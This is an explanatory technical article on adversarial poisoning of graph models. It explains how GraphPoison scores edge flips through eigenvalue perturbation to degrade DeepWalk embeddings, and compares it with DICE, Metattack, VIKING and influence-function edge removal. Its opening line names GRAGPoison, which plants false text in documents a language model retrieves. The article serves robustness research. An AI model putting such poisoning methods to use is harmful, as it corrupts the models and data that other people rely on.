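GraphPoison attacks node embeddings instead of a classifier. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) published the attack without a short name in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, and Chen and colleagues named it GraphPoison for their removal-only comparison. DeepRobust's *Node Embedding Attack and Defense* page lists the same method as NodeEmbeddingAttack, which some papers shorten to NEA. The similarly named GRAGPoison, from *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), is an unrelated attack that plants false text in the documents a language model searches before answering.

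Unlike DICE and Metattack, GraphPoison uses only the adjacency matrix. It tries to make the embeddings a poor summary of the graph, regardless of how they are later used. Sun, Tang and colleagues attacked the same family of methods at about the same time in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018).

### DeepWalk as a matrix factorisation

The attack targets DeepWalk, a popular embedding method. DeepWalk starts at a node, repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, and records the path. It treats many such paths as sentences and feeds them to a model designed to learn word meanings, which gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, can then predict a node's class from its vector. DeepWalk itself uses no node features or labels.

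Random walks are an obstacle for an attacker. Flipping an edge changes which walks are possible, and a program can't compute a gradient through random sampling, so Metattack's approach does not carry over directly. Bojchevski and Günnemann get around this with an earlier result by Qiu and colleagues, who showed that DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of degrees, this time without self-links, and let $P = D^{-1}A$, so that $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a walker at node $i$ steps to node $j$. The matrix is

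$$\hat{M} = \log\big(\max(M, 1)\big), \qquad M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\,S, \qquad S = \Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r\Big) D^{-1}.$$

Here $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees. The window size $T$ sets how many steps apart two nodes may be and still count as close together. The number $b$ sets how many random pairs the model sees as counterexamples for each real pair. Written out for one pair of nodes, the formula is easier to read:

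$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T}\frac{(P^r)_{ij}}{d_j/\mathrm{vol}(A)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that a walker from $i$ is at $j$ after $r$ steps, and the denominator is the share of time a long random walk spends at $j$. A large entry therefore means that $j$ appears near $i$ in random walks much more often than it appears overall.

DeepWalk's embedding with $K$ numbers per node comes from the singular value decomposition of $\hat{M}$, which splits a matrix into simple layers and gives each a size, its singular value $\sigma_p$. The embedding keeps the $K$ largest layers, and its loss is the combined size of the rest:

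$$\mathcal{L} = \Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{N} \sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

An attacker who wants a bad embedding should therefore choose the flips that make the discarded part as large as possible. The formula already assumes the best embedding for each graph, so the attacker doesn't need to solve an inner training problem.

### Scoring a flip without retraining

Recomputing the decomposition for every candidate flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that $S$ depends on the numbers $\lambda_y$ and vectors $u_y$ that solve

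$$A u_y = \lambda_y D u_y, \qquad \text{because} \qquad S = U\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}\Lambda^r\Big)U^T,$$

where $U$ holds the vectors and $\Lambda$ the numbers. These are the generalised eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $A$. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and others close to 1 indicate parts of the graph with few links between them.

Flipping the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes two entries of $A$ and two of $D$. Perturbation theory, which estimates how eigenvalues respond to small changes in a matrix, then gives

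$$\Delta\lambda_y \approx \Delta w_{ij}\,\big(2u_{yi}u_{yj} - \lambda_y(u_{yi}^2 + u_{yj}^2)\big), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = 1 - 2A_{ij}.$$

The factor $\Delta w_{ij}$ is $+1$ for an addition and $-1$ for a removal, as in Metattack's score. The eigenvectors must have a particular scale, $u_y^T D u_y = 1$. Rearranging the bracket shows which edges matter:

$$2u_{yi}u_{yj} - \lambda_y(u_{yi}^2 + u_{yj}^2) = -(u_{yi}-u_{yj})^2 + (1-\lambda_y)(u_{yi}^2+u_{yj}^2).$$

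For an eigenvalue close to 1, the first term dominates unless the two nodes have similar entries. Nodes on opposite sides of a division in the graph have very different entries, so removing an edge between them raises the eigenvalue and adding one lowers it.

The attack turns the new eigenvalues $\tilde\lambda'_y$ into an estimated loss in two steps:

$$s_y = \frac{\big|\tilde\lambda'_y + (\tilde\lambda'_y)^2 + \dots + (\tilde\lambda'_y)^T\big|}{d'_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)+2\Delta w_{ij}}{T\,b}\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{N}\tilde\sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

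Here $d'_{\min}$ is the smallest degree after the flip, and $\tilde\sigma_p$ is the $p$-th largest of the values $s_y$. The estimate replaces each singular value with an upper bound and ignores the logarithm in $\hat{M}$. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared the estimate with the real loss on 20,000 random flips and found a correlation of 0.90 for embeddings with 32 numbers per node. A gradient-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.11.

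### Two triangles joined by an edge

A graph of six nodes is small enough to check the formula by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one edge joins nodes 3 and 4. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the others have degree 2.

The eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue separates the triangles and has entries $(x, x, y, -y, -x, -x)$. Substituting it into $Au = \lambda Du$ gives $y = (2\lambda-1)x$ and then $6\lambda^2 - \lambda - 3 = 0$, so $\lambda = (1+\sqrt{73})/12 \approx 0.795$. With the required scale, $x \approx 0.315$ and $y \approx 0.186$.

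Suppose the attacker removes the joining edge. Then $\Delta w = -1$, and the entries at its two ends are $0.186$ and $-0.186$:

$$\Delta\lambda \approx -\big(2\cdot 0.186\cdot(-0.186) - 0.795\cdot 2\cdot 0.186^2\big) \approx 0.124.$$

The estimated new eigenvalue is therefore 0.919. The exact value is 1, because the triangles are now separate and each contributes an eigenvalue of 1. The table also includes two other flips.

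| Flip | Estimated second eigenvalue | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the edge between the triangles (3–4) | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Remove an edge inside a triangle (1–2) | 0.755 | 0.737 |
| Add a second edge between the triangles (1–6) | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The estimates all have the right direction, but their size is off by up to 0.14, because one flip is a large change in a graph with seven edges. On Cora, where one flip is a tiny change, Bojchevski and Günnemann found errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. The formula is correct in their paper, but their conference poster prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would make the first estimate only 0.809.

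Removing the joining edge can raise or lower the estimated loss, depending on the length of the embedding. With $T = b = 5$, as in the experiments, an embedding with one number per node discards the second eigenvalue, and the loss rises from 0.765 to 0.953. An embedding with two numbers keeps that eigenvalue, and the loss falls from 0.185 to 0.160. If the triangles were two classes, the joining edge would be a misleading cross-class link, and a GCN would do better without it, even though the attacker's objective favors removing it in the one-number case.

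### From scores to an attack

The untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Compute the generalised eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
2. Draw up the candidates. For removals, these are all edges except one random edge per node, which the attack leaves alone so that no node loses all its links. For additions, they are a random sample of the missing edges.
3. Estimate the loss after each candidate flip.
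4. Make the $f$ flips with the highest estimated loss, where $f$ is the budget.

The attack scores every candidate flip on the original graph and selects the highest-scoring ones, whereas Metattack retrains its surrogate model after each flip. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried recomputing the eigenvalues during the attack and saw no benefit. The running time is of order $|V|\cdot|E| + C\cdot|V|\log|V|$ for $C$ candidates, and computing the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds on their graphs.

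The attack searches additions less thoroughly than removals because it considers only a random sample of them. On the Cora graph (called Cora-ML above), the sample contains 20,000 of the roughly 3.9 million node pairs without an edge, or 0.5%. For removals, the attack considers about two thirds of all edges or more. Any advantage of removal in these experiments may be partly due to this difference.

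### Removals and additions in the original experiments

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested edge additions and removals separately. After each attack they reran DeepWalk to get 64-dimensional node embeddings, trained a logistic regression on them and measured how well it classified the nodes. They describe classification as only a proxy for embedding quality, because the untargeted attack is not designed to reduce classification accuracy.

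On Cora, the attack did up to about five points more damage than the strongest of several simple rules, such as removing edges between high-degree nodes. On Polblogs, adding 6% more edges, about 1,000 links, lowered classification performance by more than 23%, but the embeddings were more robust to removals. The network's density is a likely reason. Blogs there have 27 links on average, so removing 6% of the links leaves an average of more than 25, and the walks still stay mostly among blogs on the same political side.

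An "add-by-remove" strategy worked better than directly choosing which edges to add. The attacker first adds several times as many random edges as the budget allows, then scores them for removal and removes most of them. With a budget of 500, for example, an attacker could add 1,500 edges and remove 1,000, leaving 500 new edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann report the improvement but don't explain it.

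To represent an attacker who controls only part of a network, they also put 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes off limits at random and discarded every candidate that touched one. With half the nodes off limits, about a quarter of all pairs remain. The attack weakened as the restriction grew, but it still damaged the embeddings and beat the simple rules at every level.

Neither node degree nor edge centrality (how important an edge is to the network's connections) explained which edges the attack picked. The 1,000 highest-ranked edges on Cora connected nodes of low, medium and high degree, and the centrality of these edges looked similar to that of the rest, so Structack's rule of targeting low-degree nodes would not reproduce this attack.

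A targeted version estimates how a flip changes a node's embedding as well as the eigenvalues. It also uses the target's true class and a classifier trained on the clean embedding, so it is no longer independent of labels. With a budget of the target's degree plus three, it caused 77.89% of Cora nodes to be misclassified on average, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Another version attacks link prediction, the task of predicting which pairs of nodes share an edge, without flipping the target pairs themselves. Flipping about 12.5% of Cora's edges lowered performance by almost 10%, and removals had a stronger effect than additions in this task. Whether removing or adding edges worked better thus depended on the task and the graph.

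### Transfer to a GCN

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested whether edge flips chosen to harm DeepWalk also harm other models, such as a GCN. They used only removals, deleting the 250 or 500 highest-ranked edges and training several such models on the resulting graph. The table shows the percentage change in F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, for the attack and for a simple rule that removes the most central edges.

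| Graph | Edges removed | GraphPoison: DeepWalk | GraphPoison: GCN | Central edges: DeepWalk | Central edges: GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 250 (3.1%) | −3.97 | −3.34 | −0.65 | −6.33 |
| Cora | 500 (6.3%) | −4.71 | −2.33 | −1.22 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer | 250 (6.8%) | −5.73 | −2.21 | −1.16 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer | 500 (13.6%) | −11.47 | −8.61 | −2.33 | −1.40 |

The attack carries over to some extent, most clearly on Citeseer at 500 removals. But the GCN results on Cora are erratic. Doubling the number of removals reduced the damage, and the simple rule's effect fell from 6.33 to 0.64, so differences of a few points in these columns may be noise. At 250 removals on Cora, the simple rule harmed the GCN nearly twice as much as GraphPoison did.

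The attack's objective ignores node features and labels, which could explain a weak effect on a GCN. After the attack removes a citation, a GCN can still use the paper's words, whereas DeepWalk uses only the graph, so the same removal may damage the embedding but barely affect the GCN. Because the attack ignores labels, it may also remove misleading edges between classes, which would help the GCN.

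The attack also has no information about which nodes have labels. In the standard split of Cora, only about a tenth of the edges touch one of the 140 labelled papers, so if the removals were spread evenly, about 28 of the 271 would touch a labelled paper. By contrast, nearly all of Metattack's flips on Citeseer involved a labelled node. Finally, the objective counts walks of up to five steps, while a two-layer GCN combines information from at most two steps away. Bojchevski and Günnemann did not test these explanations separately. In Chen and colleagues' removal-only test, GraphPoison harmed a GCN about as little as DICE did.

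### What labels add to the search

*VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) later measured the effects of edge removal and edge addition on both embeddings and a GCN. It reran Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack and compared it with random flips and with its own attack, which uses the true class of every node. VIKING's attack computes the share of each node's neighbours that are in the node's own class, treats these shares as a vector, and picks the flips that reduce the vector's length the most.

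This rule favours additions, particularly at nodes with few links. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, removing one leaves the same-class share at 100%. Adding one neighbour from another class lowers it to 50% for a node that had one link, and to 91% for a node that had ten.

The table shows how many points the micro F1 score lost after 1,000 flips (about 12.5% of the edges) on Cora. This score equals accuracy when every node has exactly one class. Skip-gram is the usual way to train DeepWalk, and node2vec and LINE are two other embedding methods.

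| Flips | DeepWalk (skip-gram) | node2vec | LINE | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| GraphPoison additions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| VIKING additions | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Random removals | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GraphPoison removals | 7 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| VIKING removals | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

GraphPoison was the strongest removal attack on all three embedding methods, even though VIKING had access to the labels. The same removals lowered the GCN's score by only three points, whereas VIKING's removals lost much less of their effect on the GCN. This supports the idea that GraphPoison's objective selects edges that matter specifically to embeddings.

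GraphPoison's chosen additions did less damage than random ones in every column. This may be because, as in the triangle example, a new link between distant parts of a graph lowers the large eigenvalues, so it can make the graph easier to summarise in a few numbers even though it mixes the classes. An attack that maximises the loss would then avoid some of the additions that do the most damage to classification. This would also fit Bojchevski and Günnemann's finding that choosing additions directly was worse than add-by-remove.

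Removing edges is therefore GraphPoison's stronger mode on Cora, and forbidding additions weakens it little there. VIKING and random flips both damaged the GCN more by adding edges than by removing them. An attacker can also benefit from labels without having all of them. Gupta and Chakraborty tested a version of VIKING that is given 10% of the labels and predicts the rest from DeepWalk embeddings, and found it comparable to the full version.

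### Which edit harms embeddings more

The results so far depend on how well each attack searches. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, instead applied random flips and simple rules to ten embedding methods. They did not test GraphPoison. They rank additions above removals in one place and below them in another because the ranking depends on the budget and the task.

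For node classification on Cora and Citeseer, additions did more damage than removals at budgets of up to 20% of the edges, and removals did more above that. At exactly 20%, additions still did more damage for every embedding method on Citeseer. For network reconstruction, where the task is to recover the original edges from the embedding, removals did slightly more damage at 20%. Most attacks on node classifiers use budgets of 5% or less, so the finding that additions do more damage is the relevant one for them.

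The reversal at large budgets happens because heavy deletion leaves most papers with no links, and an embedding built only from links contains no useful information about those papers. Deleting 90% of the 5,069 edges in this version of Cora leaves 507, which can touch at most 1,014 of the 2,485 papers, so at least 59% have no links. Adding 90% more edges keeps every original citation, and these still make up more than half of the total.

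The exact crossing point also depends on whether removals may disconnect the graph. They could in the test with varying budgets, but not in the comparison at 20%, unless stated otherwise. Mara and colleagues found that random removals left an average score of 0.651 when the graph had to stay connected and 0.612 when it did not. For removals aimed at high-degree nodes, the scores were 0.637 and 0.606. Requiring the graph to stay connected thus weakens removal attacks by a few hundredths and does not affect additions.

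Rewiring, which replaces one edge with another, did more damage to node classification than adding or removing edges alone. However, the comparison of random attacks favours rewiring, because each rewired edge counts once against the budget although it takes two flips. DICE avoids this problem because it counts each addition or removal separately, and it also did more damage than the additions and removals that used labels. A mixture of edits may therefore be better than either kind alone.

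Which edges were flipped mattered surprisingly little. Mara and colleagues found that rules with access to the true labels were not significantly stronger than rules based on node degree. The most damaging removal rule cut links between high-degree and low-degree nodes, which leaves the low-degree nodes with even less information.

Mara and colleagues tested node2vec on a strongly heterophilic graph, a university database whose nodes are students, professors, courses and rooms, and where no edge joins two nodes of the same type. Adding edges between nodes of different types lowered the error rate, and adding more lowered it further. They suggest that the extra edges made the embedding more compact. Removing edges did not have this effect.

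## DICE, GraphPoison and Metattack compared on edge removal alone

DICE makes random edits guided by class labels, GraphPoison attacks node embeddings, and Metattack makes greedy edits chosen by gradients through training. Chen and colleagues compared all three, restricted to removing edges, with an attack of their own. Their attack deletes the edges whose removal it estimates would do the most damage. It applies a more general method for measuring how much each edge matters to a trained model without retraining it.

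### Estimating a removal without retraining

The method uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics for estimating how a model's trained weights would change if one training example were missing. Influence functions work best when the training loss has a single minimum, so Chen and colleagues apply the method to SGC, whose training loss is convex.

Let $N$ be the number of labelled nodes, $z_k$ the representation that SGC computes for node $k$, $y_k$ the node's label and $\hat\theta$ the trained weights. Training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over the labelled nodes plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, that keeps the weights small. Each example counts for $1/N$ of the average. Reducing that share by a tiny amount moves the minimum slightly, and extrapolating to the whole share gives

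$$\hat\theta_{-k} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k, y_k), \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\nabla^2\ell(z_k,y_k) + \lambda I.$$

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Where the loss curves sharply, removing an example moves the weights less.

An edge is not a training example, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Removing an edge $e$ does change the representations of nearby nodes, though, and Chen and colleagues treat each changed node as one example that disappears and another that takes its place. The estimate takes four steps:

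1. Compute how the removal changes every node's representation, $\Delta(-e) = \big[S(-e)^K - S^K\big]X$, where $S(-e)$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without the edge. Row $k$ of the result, $\delta_k$, is the change for node $k$. With two layers, it is zero for every node more than two steps from both ends of the edge.
2. For each labelled node whose representation changed, compute the gradient of its loss at the new representation and subtract the gradient at the old one.
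3. Add up these differences and multiply by the inverse Hessian to get the estimated change in the weights:

$$\hat\theta(-e) - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\sum_{k \in V_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\nabla\ell(z_k+\delta_k,\, y_k) - \nabla\ell(z_k,\, y_k)\big].$$

4. Multiply the result by the gradient of the validation loss, which is the model's error on a separate set of labelled nodes. A positive number means that removing the edge should raise this loss.

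The inverse Hessian is the same for every edge, so a program needs to compute it only once. Chen and colleagues give the edge formula without the factor $1/N$. The omission doesn't matter for an attack because the factor scales every edge's score equally.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and is trained with squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta z - y)^2$, and no penalty. Two labelled nodes both have representation 1 and target 1, so training gives $\theta = 1$. Removing an edge changes the second node's representation to 0.5. The gradient of that node's loss, $(\theta z - y)z$, goes from 0 to $-0.25$, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in the weight is $-\tfrac12 \cdot (-0.25) = 0.125$. Retraining would give $\theta = 1.2$, a change of 0.2. The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian from before the removal.

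A validation node with representation 1 and target 0.8 has a loss of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.2 at $\theta = 1$, so the estimated rise in validation loss is $0.2 \cdot 0.125 = 0.025$. The actual rise is 0.06, so an attacker would be right to remove this edge but would underestimate the damage.

### How accurate the estimates are

Chen and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining SGC after single removals and comparing the change in loss with the prediction. On Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, they tested removing edges, removing nodes, and dropping labelled nodes from the loss while keeping them in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. On three larger graphs with between 119,081 and 245,861 edges, they retrained for 10,000 random edges per graph and again found a high correlation. Comparing rankings is appropriate because the attack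 uses only the order of the scores. But it uses only the top few percent of that order, and a correlation over all edges is weak evidence of how well the method ranks those edges.

The method can also score edges that don't exist yet. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues added an edge between each of 10,000 random unconnected pairs of nodes per graph, and the estimates again correlated highly with the results of retraining. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the attack to removals by choice.

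They also prove an upper limit on the error of the estimated weight change. The limit is lower when the penalty $\lambda$ is stronger, when the loss is smoother, and when the removal changes the labelled nodes' gradients less. It depends on the smallest eigenvalue of each labelled node's own Hessian. On Cora this matrix has about 10,000 rows but a rank of at most six, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. The limit then simplifies to

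$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\lambda^3}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\lVert g\rVert,$$

where $g$ is the summed change in the gradients and the constant $C$ limits how fast the second derivatives can change. No eigenvalue of $H$ is smaller than $\lambda$, so the estimate itself can never exceed $\lVert g\rVert/\lambda$. The theorem thus allows an error as large as the largest possible estimate, and it can't guarantee that the edges come out in the right order. The rank correlations are much better evidence.

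The experiments support the role of the penalty. On Citeseer, weakening the penalty lowered the correlation. Edges between high-degree nodes, which have little influence, also had fairly small errors.

### Adding up the influence of many edges

The formula gives the effect of removing one edge, but an attack removes dozens or hundreds. Chen and colleagues assume that the effect of removing several edges equals the sum of their separate effects. This lets them score every edge once on the clean graph and remove the highest-scoring ones, as GraphPoison does. Metattack instead retrains its surrogate after every flip.

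The effects of removing single edges only roughly add up. When Chen and colleagues removed random groups of 2 to 350 edges from Cora, the estimates still correlated highly with the actual effect but underestimated it more as the groups grew. Degree normalisation may be one reason. If a labelled paper has two helpful links, losing one matters little because the other gains weight. Losing both leaves the paper with only its own words, and neither single-edge score reflects this.

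Random groups are also an easy test, because the edges an attack ranks highest are more likely to interact. Edges far from every labelled node have a score of zero, so the top picks all lie near the labelled nodes. Song, Kim and Yang (2023), in *RGE*, argue that such group effects are strong, and found significant differences in the influence of groups of edges that connect to the same training node. Scores for single edges can therefore mislead about the effect of a group, even when each score is accurate.

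### What the estimates cost

Chen and colleagues timed their method against retraining SGC once for every edge:

| Graph | Influence estimates for all edges | Retraining for all edges | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25 seconds | 371 seconds | 15 times |
| Citeseer | 46 seconds | 746 seconds | 16 times |
| Pubmed | 35 seconds | 900 seconds | 26 times |

Pubmed has more than eight times as many edges as Cora, but scoring a single edge there takes about a sixth of the time. This is probably because the Hessian has one row per weight, so its size depends on the number of features and classes, not the number of nodes. On Pubmed it has 1,503 rows and takes up about 9 MB as a full matrix of 32-bit numbers, compared with 22,224 rows and about 2 GB on Citeseer. Metattack's main matrix has a row for every node, so it is largest on graphs with many nodes, such as Pubmed.

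Retraining is also surprisingly fast. An attacker could compute the exact effect of removing each edge individually in about six minutes on Cora and 15 on Pubmed. An attack based on these exact scores would have been a practical extra comparison, showing how much damage the original attack loses through errors in its estimates and how much through the assumption that influences add up.

### The removal-only results

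Before attacking a GCN, Chen and colleagues tested the ranking on SGC. They removed the 100 highest-scoring edges one at a time, retraining after each removal, and accuracy dropped significantly overall. They also found that a small proportion of the edges has most of the influence, which helps explain why deleting edges at random has so little effect.

Removing some edges helps the model. Deleting edges with negative scores, with the number chosen by validation accuracy, raised SGC's accuracy from 81.0% to 82.0% on Cora, from 78.9% to 79.7% on Pubmed and from 71.9% to 73.7% on Citeseer. An attacker who can't tell harmful edges from helpful ones will delete some of both, and the effects will partly cancel out.

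In the main comparison, the attacker has the data but not the victim model. SGC is the surrogate for the influence-based attack, and the victim is a GCN trained on the graph left after the removals. The attacker can remove 1%, 3% or 5% of the edges, which is 54, 162 or 271 edges on Cora. The table gives the GCN's test accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Dashes mark runs that exceeded the graphics card's 24 GB of memory.

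| Graph (clean accuracy) | Edges removed | DICE | GraphPoison | Metattack | Influence-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (81.10%) | 1% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| | 3% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 77.1% | 74.2% |
| | 5% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| Citeseer (70.07%) | 1% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| | 3% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 67.4% |
| | 5% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
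| Pubmed (79.80%) | 1% | 79.4% | 79.4% | – | 69.3% |
| | 3% | 79.7% | 79.7% | – | 65.2% |
| | 5% | 79.1% | 79.1% | – | 64.1% |

Metattack and the influence-based attack did clearly more damage than DICE and GraphPoison. At 5% on Cora, DICE and GraphPoison lowered the GCN's accuracy by 1.1 and 1.5 points, while Metattack and the influence-based attack lowered it by 7.8 and 8.3. On Citeseer, DICE and GraphPoison did negligible damage. The two stronger attacks both estimate how a removal would affect the training of a classifier, whereas DICE uses only whether two labels match and GraphPoison uses only the structure of the graph.

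The gap between the two stronger attacks depends more on the budget than on the graph. On Cora, the influence-based attack led Metattack by 2.3 points at 1%, 2.9 at 3% and 0.5 at 5%. On Citeseer, it led by 1.1, 1.9 and 0.7 points at the same budgets. Metattack's damage grew faster than the other attack's between 3% and 5%. Retraining after each removal should matter more as removals accumulate, because a ranking from the clean graph becomes less accurate with each one. If the trend continued, Metattack would overtake at larger budgets, but the experiment stops at 5%.

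### How much weight the numbers can bear

The gaps at 5% are five test papers out of 1,000 on Cora and seven on Citeseer. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread of these accuracies or the number of runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, a GCN's accuracy on the clean graphs varies by 0.4 or 0.5 points between runs, and the clean accuracy on Pubmed is 79.0% in one table and 79.8% in another. Differences of half a point are therefore too small to rank the two attacks. The leads of two to three points on Cora at the smaller budgets are more convincing.

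Another sign of noise is that the accuracies for DICE don't fall as the budget grows. On Cora they're 79.9%, 80.1% and 80.0%, and on Citeseer the GCN was a point more accurate after DICE removed 1% of the edges. Either DICE happened to delete misleading edges or the numbers vary by about a point for other reasons.

The comparison also lacks a row for random deletion, which would show whether DICE and GraphPoison do more damage than deleting edges at random. In Gupta and Chakraborty's experiments, deleting 1,000 random edges from Cora, almost four times the 5% budget here, did not lower a GCN's accuracy. Chen and colleagues did include a random baseline in a separate experiment, which removes labelled nodes instead of edges and averages over 25 runs. With random removal of 5%, 10% and 15% on Pubmed, accuracy was 78.9%, 79.6% and 77.3%, so even averaged results can rise when they should fall.

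GraphPoison's accuracies on Pubmed match DICE's exactly at all three budgets (79.4%, 79.7% and 79.1%), which is hard to believe. DICE deletes random same-class edges and GraphPoison ranks edges by eigenvalues, so the two would rarely delete the same ones. On the other two graphs, their results agree in only one of six cells. A copying error is more likely than a coincidence, so these three cells are poor evidence about GraphPoison on Pubmed. This barely affects the main conclusion, because GraphPoison is no stronger than DICE on Citeseer and only slightly stronger on Cora.

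The claim that the new attack beats the others by more than ten points holds only on Pubmed, where Metattack did not run. DICE and GraphPoison are weak baselines. Zügner and Günnemann designed less computationally intensive approximations of Metattack to handle graphs of about that size, and including one would have made the comparison on Pubmed stronger.

### Why Pubmed loses so much

With a budget of 1% of the edges, the influence-based attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 10.5 points on Pubmed, 3.8 on Cora and 0.8 on Citeseer. This is probably partly due to how papers define budgets. A budget set as a percentage of the edges grows with the graph, but the standard splits label only 20 nodes per class regardless of the graph's size.

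| Graph | Labelled papers | Links at labelled papers (approximate) | Removals at 1% | Removals at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 560 | 54 | 271 |
| Citeseer | 120 | 340 | 47 | 236 |
| Pubmed | 60 | 270 | 443 | 2,216 |

The third column assumes that labelled papers have the average number of links. On this assumption, a 1% budget on Pubmed is enough to remove every link of every labelled paper, with about 170 removals left over. On Cora, even a 5% budget covers only about half of the labelled papers' links. The influence-based attack gives a score of zero to edges far from any labelled paper, so it concentrates on the small region around the labelled papers without an explicit constraint.

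This would also explain why the damage on Pubmed levels off. Going from 1% to 5% adds about 1,770 removals but only 5.2 points of damage, perhaps because the attack had already removed the most important edges. This is a guess, since Chen and colleagues don't describe which edges the attack deleted. A baseline that deletes random edges of labelled papers would test it, and would show how much of the attack's advantage comes from the influence scores and how much from choosing edges near the labels.

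A ban on isolated nodes, like the one in Metattack's original experiments, would prevent the attacker from removing every edge of a labelled paper. Chen and colleagues don't mention such a rule for their attack.

### Which labels each attack uses

The influence-based attack ranks edges by their effect on the validation loss, so it needs the labels of the 500 validation papers as well as the training labels. That makes 640 labels instead of 140 on Cora, and 560 instead of 60 on Pubmed. In its standard form, Metattack uses only the training labels and replaces all the others with predictions from a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues don't say which version of Metattack they ran or whether it received the validation labels. DICE uses the labels of all papers, including the test papers, and GraphPoison uses none.

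The extra labels may not explain much. DICE has the most labels and does little damage, and even the true test labels helped Metattack on only one of three graphs in its original experiments. However, the influence-based attack and Metattack differ by only half a point, which an advantage in labels could account for. A fair test would give both attacks the validation labels, or make the influence-based attack use predicted ones.

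### What the removal-only rule does to each attack

If every attack removes the same number of edges from the same set of candidates, any difference in damage comes from which edges each attack chooses. The usual comparisons with DICE don't isolate this choice, because an attack can do more damage simply by adding more edges.

Allowing only edge removal means that most of the methods are not used as designed. DICE and Metattack normally rely on adding edges, which they can't do here. GraphPoison loses little by the restriction, but it was designed to harm embeddings, not a GCN. Only the influence-based attack is used as intended. The table therefore shows which method finds the most damaging removals, not which attack an unrestricted attacker should use.

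Metattack usually adds more edges than it removes, so its result with removal alone is stronger than one would expect. It lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 7.8 points at a 5% budget. Three teams that also let it add edges reported losses of 5.9 to 7.6 points with the same percentage budget, although an ideal attacker could never do better with fewer options. One possible reason is that those teams labelled 10% of the nodes, about twice as many as in the standard split, and a model with fewer labels may be easier to disrupt. Chen and colleagues also don't explain how they stopped Metattack from adding edges, and small differences in implementation could matter.

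### Extending the estimates to GCNs and to additions

The influence function in the removal-only comparison is limited because it assumes a convex model and accounts only for how removing an edge changes the weights. It ignores the information the edge carries when the model makes predictions.

In the one-weight example, suppose the removed edge also feeds the validation node, so that the node's representation falls from 1 to 0.5 as well. After retraining, the model predicts $1.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$ for a target of 0.8. The validation loss is 0.02, the same as before the removal. The estimated rise was 0.025, so an attacker who relied on that estimate would waste a removal.

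*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* fills both gaps. It estimates the effect of adding or removing an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ on any measure $f$, such as the validation loss, as the sum of two terms:

$$\Delta f \;\approx\; \underbrace{-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} B^{-1}\sum_{k \in V_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\nabla\ell_k(\text{edited graph}) - \nabla\ell_k(\text{original graph})\big]}_{\text{parameter shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-2a_{uv})\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{uv}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{vu}}\right)}_{\text{message propagation}}.$$

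The first term has the same form as the formula for SGC, with a different matrix, $B$, in place of the Hessian. The second term is the direct effect of the edge on the predictions with the weights held fixed. It contains the factor $1-2a_{uv}$, which Metattack also uses to turn a gradient into a score. Metattack's meta-gradient also has a direct term and a training term. The main difference is that Metattack works backwards through every training step, while the influence function starts from the finished model.

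The matrix $B$ is needed because the loss of an ordinary GCN has many minima, and its Hessian may not have a usable inverse. $B$ combines the curvature of the loss in the model's outputs, which is never negative for cross-entropy, with a small multiple of the identity matrix to guarantee that an inverse exists. Approximating the product with the inverse step by step avoids storing the full matrix.

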